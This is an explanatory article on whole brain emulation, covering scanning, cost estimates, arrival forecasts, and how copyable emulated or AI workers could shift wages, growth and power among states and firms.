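# Emulated workers and the balance of power among states and firms

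## What is an emulated worker, and why would states care about copying one?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for turning a particular person's brain into software. A machine would scan the brain in very fine detail, a program would turn the scan into a model of the brain's cells and their connections, and a computer would run the model. If the model were good enough, it would behave as that person would, with the same memories, skills and habits. Nobody has done this with a human brain. "Upload" is an older term for an emulation. An emulation that does a job is an emulated worker, and because it is software, its employer could copy it. A state or firm could then have as many trained workers as its computers could run, however few people it had.

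### From a brain to a worker

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, treated the idea as an engineering problem with three parts.

The first is the scan, in which technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and photograph all of it. Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Cutting up the brain destroys it, so this kind of scan ends the volunteer's biological life.

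Software would then build the model from the images. It would correct distortions, trace each cell, find the synapses (the junctions where cells pass signals to one another) and identify each cell's type. It would then attach a general model of that type to each cell, describing how incoming signals change the cell's inner state and what signals the cell sends out.

Then a computer has to run the whole thing, along with some sort of body and surroundings. Eth and colleagues (2013), whose summary appears in 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, count the body and environment as a fourth requirement. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson, who began this literature, expected that a mind cut off from the world would probably go mad, but that crude fingers and eyes or ears would be enough for work such as mathematics or writing novels.

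Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces thought. Hanson compared it to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing why the program works, provided they know the language it was written in. The approach assumes that there is some level of detail, perhaps the synapse, below which a simple rule can replace the finer chemistry without changing what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that emulation is not feasible without it.

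They also separate emulation from simulation, and the difference matters to an employer. Suppose a system has a state x(t), a rule f that gives its next state from its present state and its input I, and a rule g that gives its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A program that had only learned to imitate an engineer's reports might do well on familiar jobs and fail on an unfamiliar one. An emulation should handle the unfamiliar job as the engineer would, because the inner workings match. The match will never be exact, and brains are probably chaotic, so small differences grow. The workable standard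 is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the emulation does something the person might have done.

Nearly everyone who writes about the political effects makes the strong assumption that this standard has been met. Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success, from a list of brain parts up to an emulation that is conscious or counts as the same person, and they say it is not obvious how the higher grades follow from the lower ones. The grade that matters for questions of power is 6a, an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some normally human job. They say reaching it does not seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. Consciousness is a separate grade, which matters a great deal for how people ought to treat emulations but very little for what a government could do with them. In *The Most Important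 Century*, a 2021 series of essays on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks accurate emulations would be conscious, but that even if they were not, they would be just as productive, would still believe themselves conscious and would still pursue the things they valued.

### A thousand engineers for a week

If a government wants a safety review of a thousand substations and each review takes a week, an engineer who knows electricity grids would need about 19 years to do them all alone.

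Suppose the engineer agrees to a scan. The government now holds a template, the stored state from which copies start. On Monday it starts a thousand copies, each of which remembers being the engineer, and gives each one a substation to review. By the following Monday it has a thousand reviews without having trained anyone. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) makes the general point that a human worker takes a childhood and a young adulthood to train, whereas a software worker can be trained once and then copied.

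The government could also run emulations faster. An emulation sped up tenfold experiences ten hours in each real hour, and Hanson assumes that the cost of running it rises roughly in proportion. A thousand copies at that speed would finish in under 17 hours but, on Hanson's assumption, would need ten times the hardware. The government could instead use its original hardware to run one copy a thousand times faster than a human. She would do every review herself within the week and remember them all, but she would have lived through 19 years, and an hour's wait for a human colleague to call back would feel like six weeks.

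Copies can travel as data, so the government could send one to a computer near each substation, or to an embassy abroad, without moving any people. Distance matters for fast copies, though, because signals take time to travel. Hanson estimates that two minds running at human speed could meet in virtual reality from opposite sides of the Earth without noticing a delay, while minds running at 16 times that speed would have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of each other, and at 256 times, within about 60 kilometres.

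What happens on the second Monday depends on saving and deleting. If a copy has made a mess of its review, the government can restore the template and try again with an engineer who has no memory of the failure. It can save all thousand copies and pause them. It can delete 999 and let one carry on, which is close to an example of Hanson's: a plumber starts each day by splitting into a thousand copies, each does a two-hour job, and all but one then end. The survivor remembers an easy life of two-hour days. Or it can retire the copies by running them very slowly, at a thousandth of the speed and about a thousandth of the cost. (Whether the law would let it do any of this is another matter.)

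Hanson assumes that in the early period nobody can merge copies that have diverged, so the engineer who carries on has learned about only one substation. What the other 999 learned survives only in what they wrote down. The copies also began with the same blind spots, so all 1,000 may miss a fault that she tends to miss. Hanson raised a version of this worry in 1994, suggesting that large families of copies could be at a disadvantage in work that depends on varied thinking.

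A template is also a file that somebody can steal. If a rival state copied it, the government would still have its engineer, but the rival could run as many copies of that engineer as it had the capacity for. Hanson expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid about theft for their own sakes, because a single stolen copy could become millions of slaves.

### What a state's power rests on

A government today draws its power from the country's output, its skilled people, those who will fight for it, taxes, and the everyday cooperation of its citizens. All five depend on people, and copying emulated workers would affect some of these sources more than others.

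States would care about copying workers most obviously because it could raise output. Factories can make machines faster than a country can raise and train adults, and one person with a thousand machines is, as Hanson put it, not much more productive than one with five hundred. Emulation would let states add labour by buying hardware. This would apply first to office work. Hanson guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of emulations' work would take place at virtual desks, and the rest would need physical bodies, which have to be built. How much this would change which countries are rich depends on wages and growth as well as on the number of workers.

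The change might be greater still for skilled workers, because a state could copy one expert instead of having to find or train many. A small country with one outstanding reactor designer and a great deal of computing power could staff a whole nuclear programme with copies of her, at least for the work that suits her. A large country with few computers would then lose most of the advantage of having ten thousand competent designers.

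Hanson and Karnofsky disagree about the military effects of emulation. In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military implications beyond the dangers of any sudden change. A soldier with a recent backup need not fear death, and the commander loses a body and some hardware but keeps the soldier's experience. Hanson thought this only made soldiers cheaper and didn't settle whether attack or defence would have the advantage. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, expects emulations to become the dominant military and political players through their numbers and speed. The two are partly answering different questions. If every state gets cheaper soldiers at once, the balance of power may hardly change, which fits Hanson's view, but it would change if one state got them first or had far more computers. Even then, copies would replace planners, analysts and drone pilots much sooner than infantry, because holding territory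 requires a body of some kind.

The effect on taxes is less clear. A state collects taxes largely to pay for other people's work. If it ran its own emulated workers, it would pay for electricity and computers instead. It would still need revenue for those, and the hardware's owners would be the obvious people to tax. Hanson proposed taxing emulations and copies rather than banning them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose from the change.

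States also need people's cooperation, and here the stakes are probably highest and the evidence thinnest. Officials can stall, soldiers can refuse to fire, taxpayers can hide their income, and any of them can leave. A government whose clerks, police and officers were copies would need the cooperation of far fewer people. But an emulation is a copy of a person, so it can refuse too. In Hanson's description, you ask it to do a job and maybe it will, "if you give it enough reason". Copies can therefore replace citizens' cooperation only to the extent that they are more willing than citizens, and the definition of emulation doesn't guarantee that they will be.

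Copying workers cannot supply land, raw materials, energy or computer chips, and a state that relied on emulated workers would depend on energy and chips more than any state does now. Firms also matter because emulated workers would need computing hardware. A company that owns large data centres has no army, courts or power to tax, but emulation could give it a workforce on the scale of a country's.

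### The extreme case

If copying emulated workers can replace much of what a state needs from its people, a state or firm that gets well ahead in it might become very powerful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two terms for how powerful it could become.

*Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder need not use it. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion thread for an online reading group, readers debated whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945. One thought that the first atom bombs, used without scruple against Soviet cities, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have broken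 it. Their disagreement illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a lead is decisive, even with hindsight.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory (Bostrom, 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. One of Bostrom's examples is an emulation that is enhanced far beyond human intelligence and then takes over the world. A decisive strategic advantage could lead to a singleton, but states could also form one by agreement when none of them is dominant. A country with such an advantage could also decline to use it, leaving the world as divided as before.

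### How the idea developed

Emulation was a common theme in science fiction well before anyone worked out its economics. In "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson asked how copyable workers would affect wages, population and politics. He assumed that emulation would arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do.

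Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap added an account of the engineering. It grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where neuroscientists and computing experts went through the steps needed to emulate a brain and deliberately left the social consequences aside. Hanson returned to those consequences in a 2008 conference paper, *Economics of brain emulation*.

Over the next few years, writers on emulation also took up power and risk. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, turned from the labour market to relations among copies of the same person. He introduced the superorganism, a group of related copies each ready to sacrifice itself for the group. He and Anna Salamon also considered whether emulation could be a stepping stone towards safe AGI, the subject of Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. Eckersley and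 Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, added computer security and whether developers should work in the open to the discussion. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveyed the moral problems, including those of emulating animals first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, treats emulation as one of several routes to minds far beyond the human, along with AI, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

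Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the longest treatment, with over 500 pages on how emulations might work, live and organise themselves. He had explained the method in his 2012 talk. He applies standard social science to emulations, assuming a competitive market with little regulation, and works out what follows. He chose that market as a reference point and said then that he was not ruling out concentrations of power.

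## How soon could emulated workers arrive, and how many could be run at first?

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. By late 2026 researchers had complete wiring maps for worms and fruit flies, and computer models that reproduce a few of those animals' behaviours. The arrival date of emulated workers depends on how fast that work scales up, and the number that could run at first depends on the supply and price of computing power by then.

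### What researchers have mapped and simulated

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the first survey of the field on this scale in almost 20 years. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The work involves mapping how an animal's neurons connect, recording their activity in the living animal, and building a model that fits both. Schons, who led the project, added dates and budgets in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). This table combines the two accounts.

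| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | Recorded at once | Furthest simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, for about ten worms | about half the neurons | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, checking under way | about 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch single signals | some eye and swimming responses |
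| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | most of the brain, but not cell by cell | feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million neurons | patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | about 100 neurons from one probe | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The human simulation in the last row showed that a large computer can keep track of that many neurons, but it didn't copy any person's brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, though MRI cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

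Most of the recent news comes from work on flies. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* the largest brain map so far, covering the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. The nerve cord carries movement signals to the body, so a simulated brain can now in principle steer a virtual fly. Within two weeks, people were posting videos of fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations with published code and found that most don't run the whole loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had memorized one track and made little use of what it saw.

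In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have put a full fruit-fly brain emulation into a virtual body, and said it would emulate a mouse within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published code was for a brain model already described in *Nature* in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

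That 2024 model gives a good idea of how much a simulation can reproduce from a wiring map. Every neuron had identical electrical properties, and the strength of each connection was the number of synapses in the map multiplied by a single constant, found by trial and error. Activating the neurons that taste sugar produced a feeding response that roughly matched recordings from real flies. But most of the virtual brain stayed silent, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn. Flies are also a favourable case because, as Mineault points out, their brains are wired much alike and wiring drives most of what they do, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. An emulated engineer would need to retain what the original had learned to be useful to an employer.

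### What is missing for a human brain

A wiring map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Researchers can work some of this out by recording neurons' activity and then mapping the same animal's brain, but few such paired datasets exist. They cannot make these recordings throughout a large brain, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that anyone emulating a mouse or a human will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Nobody can yet make such inferences reliably, even for a worm.

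Most models also leave out long-term learning and the chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole circuits respond. These omissions matter more for a worker than for a laboratory model. An emulation with fixed synapses might talk sensibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't remember its instructions the next day.

Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill more than 2 billion terabytes. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and Schons calculates that it would have to fall to about one cent for a human map to cost $1 billion. Much of the past cost was paying people to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron, and Google's newer tracing software cuts that labour by a factor of about 80. Even so, at current prices for microscopes and storage, Schons estimates that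 a first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions.

Brain emulation has been held back so far by a lack of data to set the model's parameters, rather than by a lack of computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times more than a worm has, yet there is still no good emulation of a worm.

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons could come within three to eight years. If that works, Schons's optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. The costs could be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation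 a few decades away and treats it as something that will eventually happen.

Even the late 2040s may be too early for an emulated worker. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any particular person's memories or professional training. Emulating a specific engineer would require capturing the details that distinguish her brain from the average, and Schons gives no date for that.

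### What one emulation would cost on today's hardware

If the neuroscience were finished tomorrow, one human emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips (H100-equivalents) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, according to a rough estimate from 2026. An AI model did much of the arithmetic, and nobody has checked the result against a working simulation, but the steps are easy to follow.

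The starting point is a fairly detailed model that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and each one takes about 80,000 operations a second:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 × 10⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The neurons add about 2 per cent. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on the irregular calculations in brain simulation, so this model would need about 200,000 H100s. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles that number.

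Most of this computation would be wasted, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and nearly all the updates change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it might cut the work by a factor of 10 to 50, and storing numbers less precisely would halve it again. About 5,000 chips could then do the computation, but they wouldn't have enough memory to hold the brain. The state of all its synapses takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which gives the estimate of 40,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 and the low estimate of 10,000 assume that the program can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the person behaves. The hourly costs assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

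The same calculation implies a limit on speed. All the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next, and at human speed a step lasts 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, the neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron calculations. Running at up to about five times human speed adds almost nothing to the cost, because the chips are needed mainly for their memory. Hanson assumes instead that cost rises in proportion to speed.

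Several of these steps could be wrong by a large factor. Nobody knows whether five compartments per neuron are too few or far more than necessary, and nobody has tried deleting weak synapses on this scale in a detailed brain model. The time needed to pass signals among tens of thousands of chips is also partly a guess. Passing signals was the main thing that slowed the Fudan simulation, whose chips spent much of their time waiting for each other. Schons also arrives at about 20,000 chips, with memory as the main obstacle. But that estimate is for much simpler neurons, and both figures draw on data from the same project, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

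Still, the estimate is good enough to work out what running a thousand emulated grid engineers would take today. At 20,000 chips each, they would need 20 million H100-equivalents, about half of the 40 million assumed to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. Running them for a week would cost about $6.7 billion. Two hundred copies at five times human speed could do the same thousand reviews for about $1.3 billion, or $1.3 million per substation. An hour of an emulation's working time would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior human professional. At those prices, a government might emulate one or two irreplaceable people, but it would hire humans for the rest of the work.

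The price of running emulations would have to halve between five and eight times to match the human's $200 an hour. If it halved every three years (an arbitrary pace, for illustration), that would take roughly 16 to 23 years, about as long as Schons's optimistic estimate for the science.

### Why the last missing piece matters

If the science of emulation took much longer to develop than the hardware, emulated workers would be cheap from the start. The computing power already in place when emulation first works, called a hardware overhang, determines how many copies can run at once.

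Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate the size of the overhang. In his model, emulation arrives when four conditions hold: computers are powerful enough to run a brain in enough detail, some project has the budget to buy enough of them, a scanner can capture at least one human brain at that level of detail, and neuroscientists know how to turn the scan into a working model. He drew random values for the unknowns, calculated when all four conditions would be met, and repeated this 100,000 times.

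For hardware, each run picked a level of detail, which fixed the computing power C that an emulation would need. It also picked a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path M(t) for the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. The hardware is ready in the first year when

M(t) × B ≥ C.

Serious scanning research starts at some point in the following 30 years and takes about a decade, give or take a decade. Sandberg gave neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he saw no good way to predict it. Emulation then arrives with whichever comes last:

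T(emulation) = max{T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)}.

Of the runs in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. In 20 per cent of all runs it never arrived, because computers never became good enough. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

These dates come from a computer model based on one author's guesses from 2014. Sandberg acknowledges this and recommends taking them with "a great deal of salt". They also depend heavily on how he projected the price of computing, even when his assumptions about brains and scanners stayed the same. With an older set of price data, the median moved to 2059 and neuroscience became the piece most often completed last, in 51 per cent of cases. With a simple exponential curve, the median moved to 2115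 and hardware generally came last.

The more useful result is how many emulations $1 million could buy when they first arrive. Sandberg chose that sum because an emulation at about that price would start to compete with human workers. If hardware comes last, $1 million buys between 0.001 and 1 emulations, because a project has only just become able to afford the first one and may have spent up to $1 billion on it. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, $1 million can buy far more. The most tightly clustered half of all his runs stay below 1,000 emulations, but the top quarter start at several billion and the top tenth at 10¹⁶. Sandberg doubted how much weight to give those extreme cases, which arise when brains are unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computing has been getting cheaper for decades.

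Which technology arrives last matters politically. Suppose a government has $1 billion for hardware and the price of computing halves every two years. If hardware is the last technology needed, the government can run one emulation in the first year, 32 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty, which gives legislators, unions and rival governments two decades to react. If the hardware is ready on the same date but neuroscientists take another twenty years to learn how to use the scans, the government can run about 1,000 emulations from the start, and its rivals may have had no reason to prepare.

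Sandberg expected plenty of warning if hardware is the last requirement to be met, because researchers would emulate small animals long before they had the computing power to emulate a human. In his scenarios where neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could come while most people thought the field was stuck. If scanning comes last, a few brains might serve as templates for many workers, so it would matter a great deal whose brains they were.

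The work of 2025 and 2026 makes a hardware-last arrival look less likely than it did in his main results. Researchers are short of data and of ways to infer function from structure, while AI companies are buying enormous numbers of chips for other purposes. If emulation takes until the 2050s or later, a large overhang seems quite likely. A complete surprise doesn't seem likely, because a project that had to spend tens of billions of dollars on microscopes and laboratories would be hard to hide, and its researchers would want to test their methods on mice first. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that worms and other simple animals will be emulated before humans, which will give society some time to adapt. The step from one working emulation to thousands could still be sudden, because it would need only chips and electricity.

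Electricity might slow that step. In most of Sandberg's runs, an emulation used far more power than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity supply at the time he wrote.

### AI may supply copyable workers first

Hanson assumed in 1994 that emulation would come before AGI. That order now looks very unlikely, which is the most serious objection to the whole literature on emulated workers. If firms and states can already copy cheaper and at least equally capable AI workers by the time emulation arrives, few of them will need emulated workers.

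AI already does some of the skilled work in brain research. Google's tracing software can make most of the corrections to brain maps that people used to make, and an AI model did much of the arithmetic behind the cost estimate above. The owners of these systems can copy them without scanning anyone's brain.

AI also takes far less hardware to run than an emulation would. The 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware would still run 200 of them.

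However, a detailed copy of the brain's biology may use far more computation than is needed to reproduce its thinking. Carlsmith's central estimate from 2020 is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain's useful work, several hundred times fewer than even the trimmed-down emulation above would need. Engineers might therefore find a version of an emulation that costs much less to run, although it might not stay faithful to the person over months of work, and AI would probably get cheaper in the meantime.

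AI could also make emulation arrive sooner. If AGI arrived tomorrow, researchers would still have to grow neurons to study how they learn, test the methods on at least one mouse, and then slice and image a human brain. The 2026 estimate of hardware costs also puts this work at about six months if everything goes right the first time, and more likely over a year. Schons is more sceptical about how much AI can speed up work that depends on handling tissue. In either case, AI workers that could be copied would already exist when emulations arrived.

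Emulation could overtake other forms of AI if governments agreed to stop AI development but allowed brain research to continue. Some people want to speed up emulation for this reason, but without such an agreement it seems unlikely to catch up. 80,000 Hours thinks emulation is likely this century unless other forms of AI come first, and as of late 2026 they seem more likely than not to do so.

### Which arguments need a human original

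The objection does much more damage to some arguments about power than to others.

Many of the arguments about emulated workers and power apply to any workers that an owner can copy, whether or not the original was a person. If labour depends on hardware, whoever owns the most chips has the largest potential workforce. A developer that is a year ahead can use its copies to extend its lead. A thief who steals one file gets a workforce. An army can copy its planners and analysts. None of this requires a brain scan, so if AI comes first, these arguments apply sooner and with far more workers per chip. Evidence about AI companies, chip supplies and AI agents is then directly relevant. Sandberg's question about overhang also applies, because a new AI model can run on every suitable chip its owner already has.

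Other arguments depend on the worker being a copy of a particular person, and they lose most of their force if nobody ever scans a human brain. Shulman's superorganism requires copies that share one person's memories and values. The hope that emulations would be safer than AI rests on their having human motives, which people understand fairly well. Questions about consent, slavery and votes are sharpest when the worker remembers a childhood, a family and a country. A rival could also copy a general or a minister along with every secret they know, a risk that AI doesn't pose in the same form.

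A government could replace its citizens' cooperation with either emulations or AI if they obeyed, but it would get that obedience in different ways. For emulations, it would look for a loyal person to scan and could judge candidates by their past lives. An AI system's loyalty would come from its training, so the company that trained it might have more say over whom it obeyed than the government that used it.

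## How would cheap copying change which countries and firms are rich?

Cheap copying would move income from people who work for a living to the owners of what the copies need, mainly chips, electricity, land, machinery and the most useful minds. Countries and firms that own a lot of these would probably get much richer, while countries whose main asset is a large, cheap workforce could become poorer than they are now. Economists who have modelled this mostly agree on the direction of the change, but their estimates of its speed sometimes differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

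### Why wages would fall to the cost of running a copy

Hanson's 1994 argument starts with a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. She does not particularly want more copies of herself, but somebody offers to pay for one. The copy would get none of her possessions and would have to live on its earnings. She would plausibly agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, so its wages have to cover its hardware and whatever else it needs to find life tolerable. The copy could even start by borrowing the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

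While contract lawyers earn more than that minimum, each new copy pays for itself, so the supply of lawyers grows and the wage falls until another copy would only break even. If she stops agreeing to be copied before then, another lawyer can take her place. Hanson's argument holds with only a few willing people, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The wage ends up near the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large share of the new ones are copies of the same woman.

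Other trades are safe only until emulations learn them. If a trade's wage is high enough to repay the training, somebody will lend an emulation the money to learn the trade. The result is much the same if an employer owns the copies and ignores their wishes, except that wages can then fall further, to the cost of running a copy.

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the wage for each job as a sum of three costs, which amounts to

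w = h + T/c + m.

Here h is the cost of hardware and power for an hour's work, T is the cost of training one emulation (spread over its working hours), c is the number of trained copies, and m is the extra payoff needed to get a second template to compete for the job. With a million copies, T/c is close to zero, which leaves h and m.

Humans in the same jobs would have to match this wage, which could be less than they need to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives one reason: if factories and equipment grow more slowly than the number of digital workers, each extra worker has less to work with and so adds less. Wages might rise for a long time before they fall, because cheap computers in some jobs make the remaining human jobs more valuable. They could also stay high in jobs where customers insist on a human. Bryan Caplan, an economist who disputes much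 else in Hanson's work, agreed in a post on Econlib that wages would fall to what a machine needs to subsist. He and Hanson both expect humans to consume far more than that, which they would do by living off property.

### How many workers a country's chips could hold

Suppose a country has 20 million workers and 10 million H100-equivalents. At the 2026 estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation, it could run between 250 and 1,000 emulations, too few to show up in its employment statistics. If leaner software cut the requirement a thousandfold, the same chips could run 250,000 to 1 million. (If chips got a thousand times cheaper instead, the country would have to buy new ones to reach those numbers.)

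That is still only 1 to 5 per cent of the workforce by head count, but emulations could work far longer hours. The same hardware could probably run an emulation at five times human speed, so it would experience 840 hours in a 168-hour week, as many as 21 full-time employees work. The country's emulations could then do the work of 5 million to 21 million people.

The employer gets all 840 hours of work only if the copies spend none of them asleep. *Book Review: Age of Em*, a review on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how this might work for a surgeon. The hospital saves her state after a good night's rest, runs a copy until it tires, deletes it and starts the rested state again. Each copy starts rested but doesn't remember the patients that earlier copies treated. Copies that worked eight hours in every 24 and rested for the other sixteen would do a third as much work, equal to that of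 between 1.75 million and 7 million people.

Rest and speed also determine when a copy becomes cheaper than a human who earns $50 an hour. The estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 is for an hour of clock time, in which a copy running at five times human speed does five hours of work.

| How the copy runs | Cost per hour of work in 2026 | Fall needed to reach $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, no rest | $20,000 to $80,000 | 400 to 1,600 times |
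| Five times human speed, no rest | $4,000 to $16,000 | 80 to 320 times |
| Five times human speed, resting 16 hours in 24 | $12,000 to $48,000 | 240 to 960 times |

After a thousandfold fall in costs, a fast copy that never rested would cost $4 to $16 per hour of work. An owner who rented it out at the human wage of $50 an hour would make a profit of at least $34 an hour, and would want to run as many copies as possible. But the country has only 20 million workers, so adding the equivalent of several million more would push the wage well below $50.

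The country could already run the same number of AI copies. At 8 to 16 chips per copy, its 10 million chips could run 625,000 to 1.25 million copies of a leading AI model.

### Why a few people could fill most jobs

An emulation of a brilliant engineer needs no more chips than an emulation of a mediocre one. If she gets 20 per cent more done in an hour, her employer gets that much more from the same hardware and has little reason to run anyone else in that job. Employers of humans hire the second-best candidate because the best one can only be in one place. Hanson suggested in 2012 that a few hundred people, out of seven billion, might supply most of a workforce of trillions. His 1994 article suggested that the first few dozen people scanned might take nearly all the jobs if scanning stayed expensive compared with copying, because they would have a head start in experience and a proven record.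 In a mailing-list post titled *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) expected most of these early emulations to be corporate projects, since firms could profit from emulations well before most individuals could afford to be scanned.

Large owners of hardware could also more easily pay for a good template. Say it costs $10 billion to scan and train an engineer. A firm that runs a million copies of her for a year, at five times human speed and without rest, recovers the cost by adding 23 cents to the price of each hour of her work. A firm that can run only a thousand copies has to add $228.

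The price a template's owner can charge depends on the customer's next best option. Suppose hardware costs $10 an hour and a human would do the job for $50. The owner of the only suitable template can charge almost $50. If a competitor offers an equally good engineer, the price falls towards $10. If the first engineer is 20 per cent more productive than the competitor's, customers will pay at most $12 for her. A competitor will enter only if it expects to recover its $10 billion, so in a small market the first owner may keep the $40 margin.

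This is roughly how software pricing works, as Hanson pointed out. Families of copies might also agree to limit their numbers to keep their price up. Another mailing-list post, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, makes the usual point about innovation, that intellectual property would keep wages above the cost of hardware and energy until competitors found a substitute. Hanson also told io9 that some emulations would probably let anyone copy them for free, which would hold down the price of whatever work they did well. So large profits from templates seem most likely to last in jobs with few buyers or secret know-how, such as designing advanced chips, and least likely to last in jobs like bookkeeping.

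Fast copies could also make firms bigger. In Hanson's example, a firm has 341 staff and each boss manages four people. The top three layers contain 21 people, who spend most of their time in meetings. One person running 21 times faster could do all their jobs without the meetings. Even at five times human speed, she could replace the chief executive and the four deputies.

### How fast output could grow

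If workers run on computers, an economy can use its extra output to build more computers, which run more workers, who produce more output. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can build computers and the things that go with them.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put this into a standard growth model. Output Y is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. While machine workers cost more than they earn, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they pay, investors buy them until a machine worker brings the same return as any other computer, and from then on wages fall along with computer prices.

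Let a be the growth rate of general technology, n the growth rate of the human population, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Steady growth in output is then

before machine workers: g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after machine workers: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ).

Human population growth drops out of the second formula, and labour's exponent α now multiplies the fall in computer prices. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumed that technology grows by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With these values, economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, while the wage of each one halves every two years.

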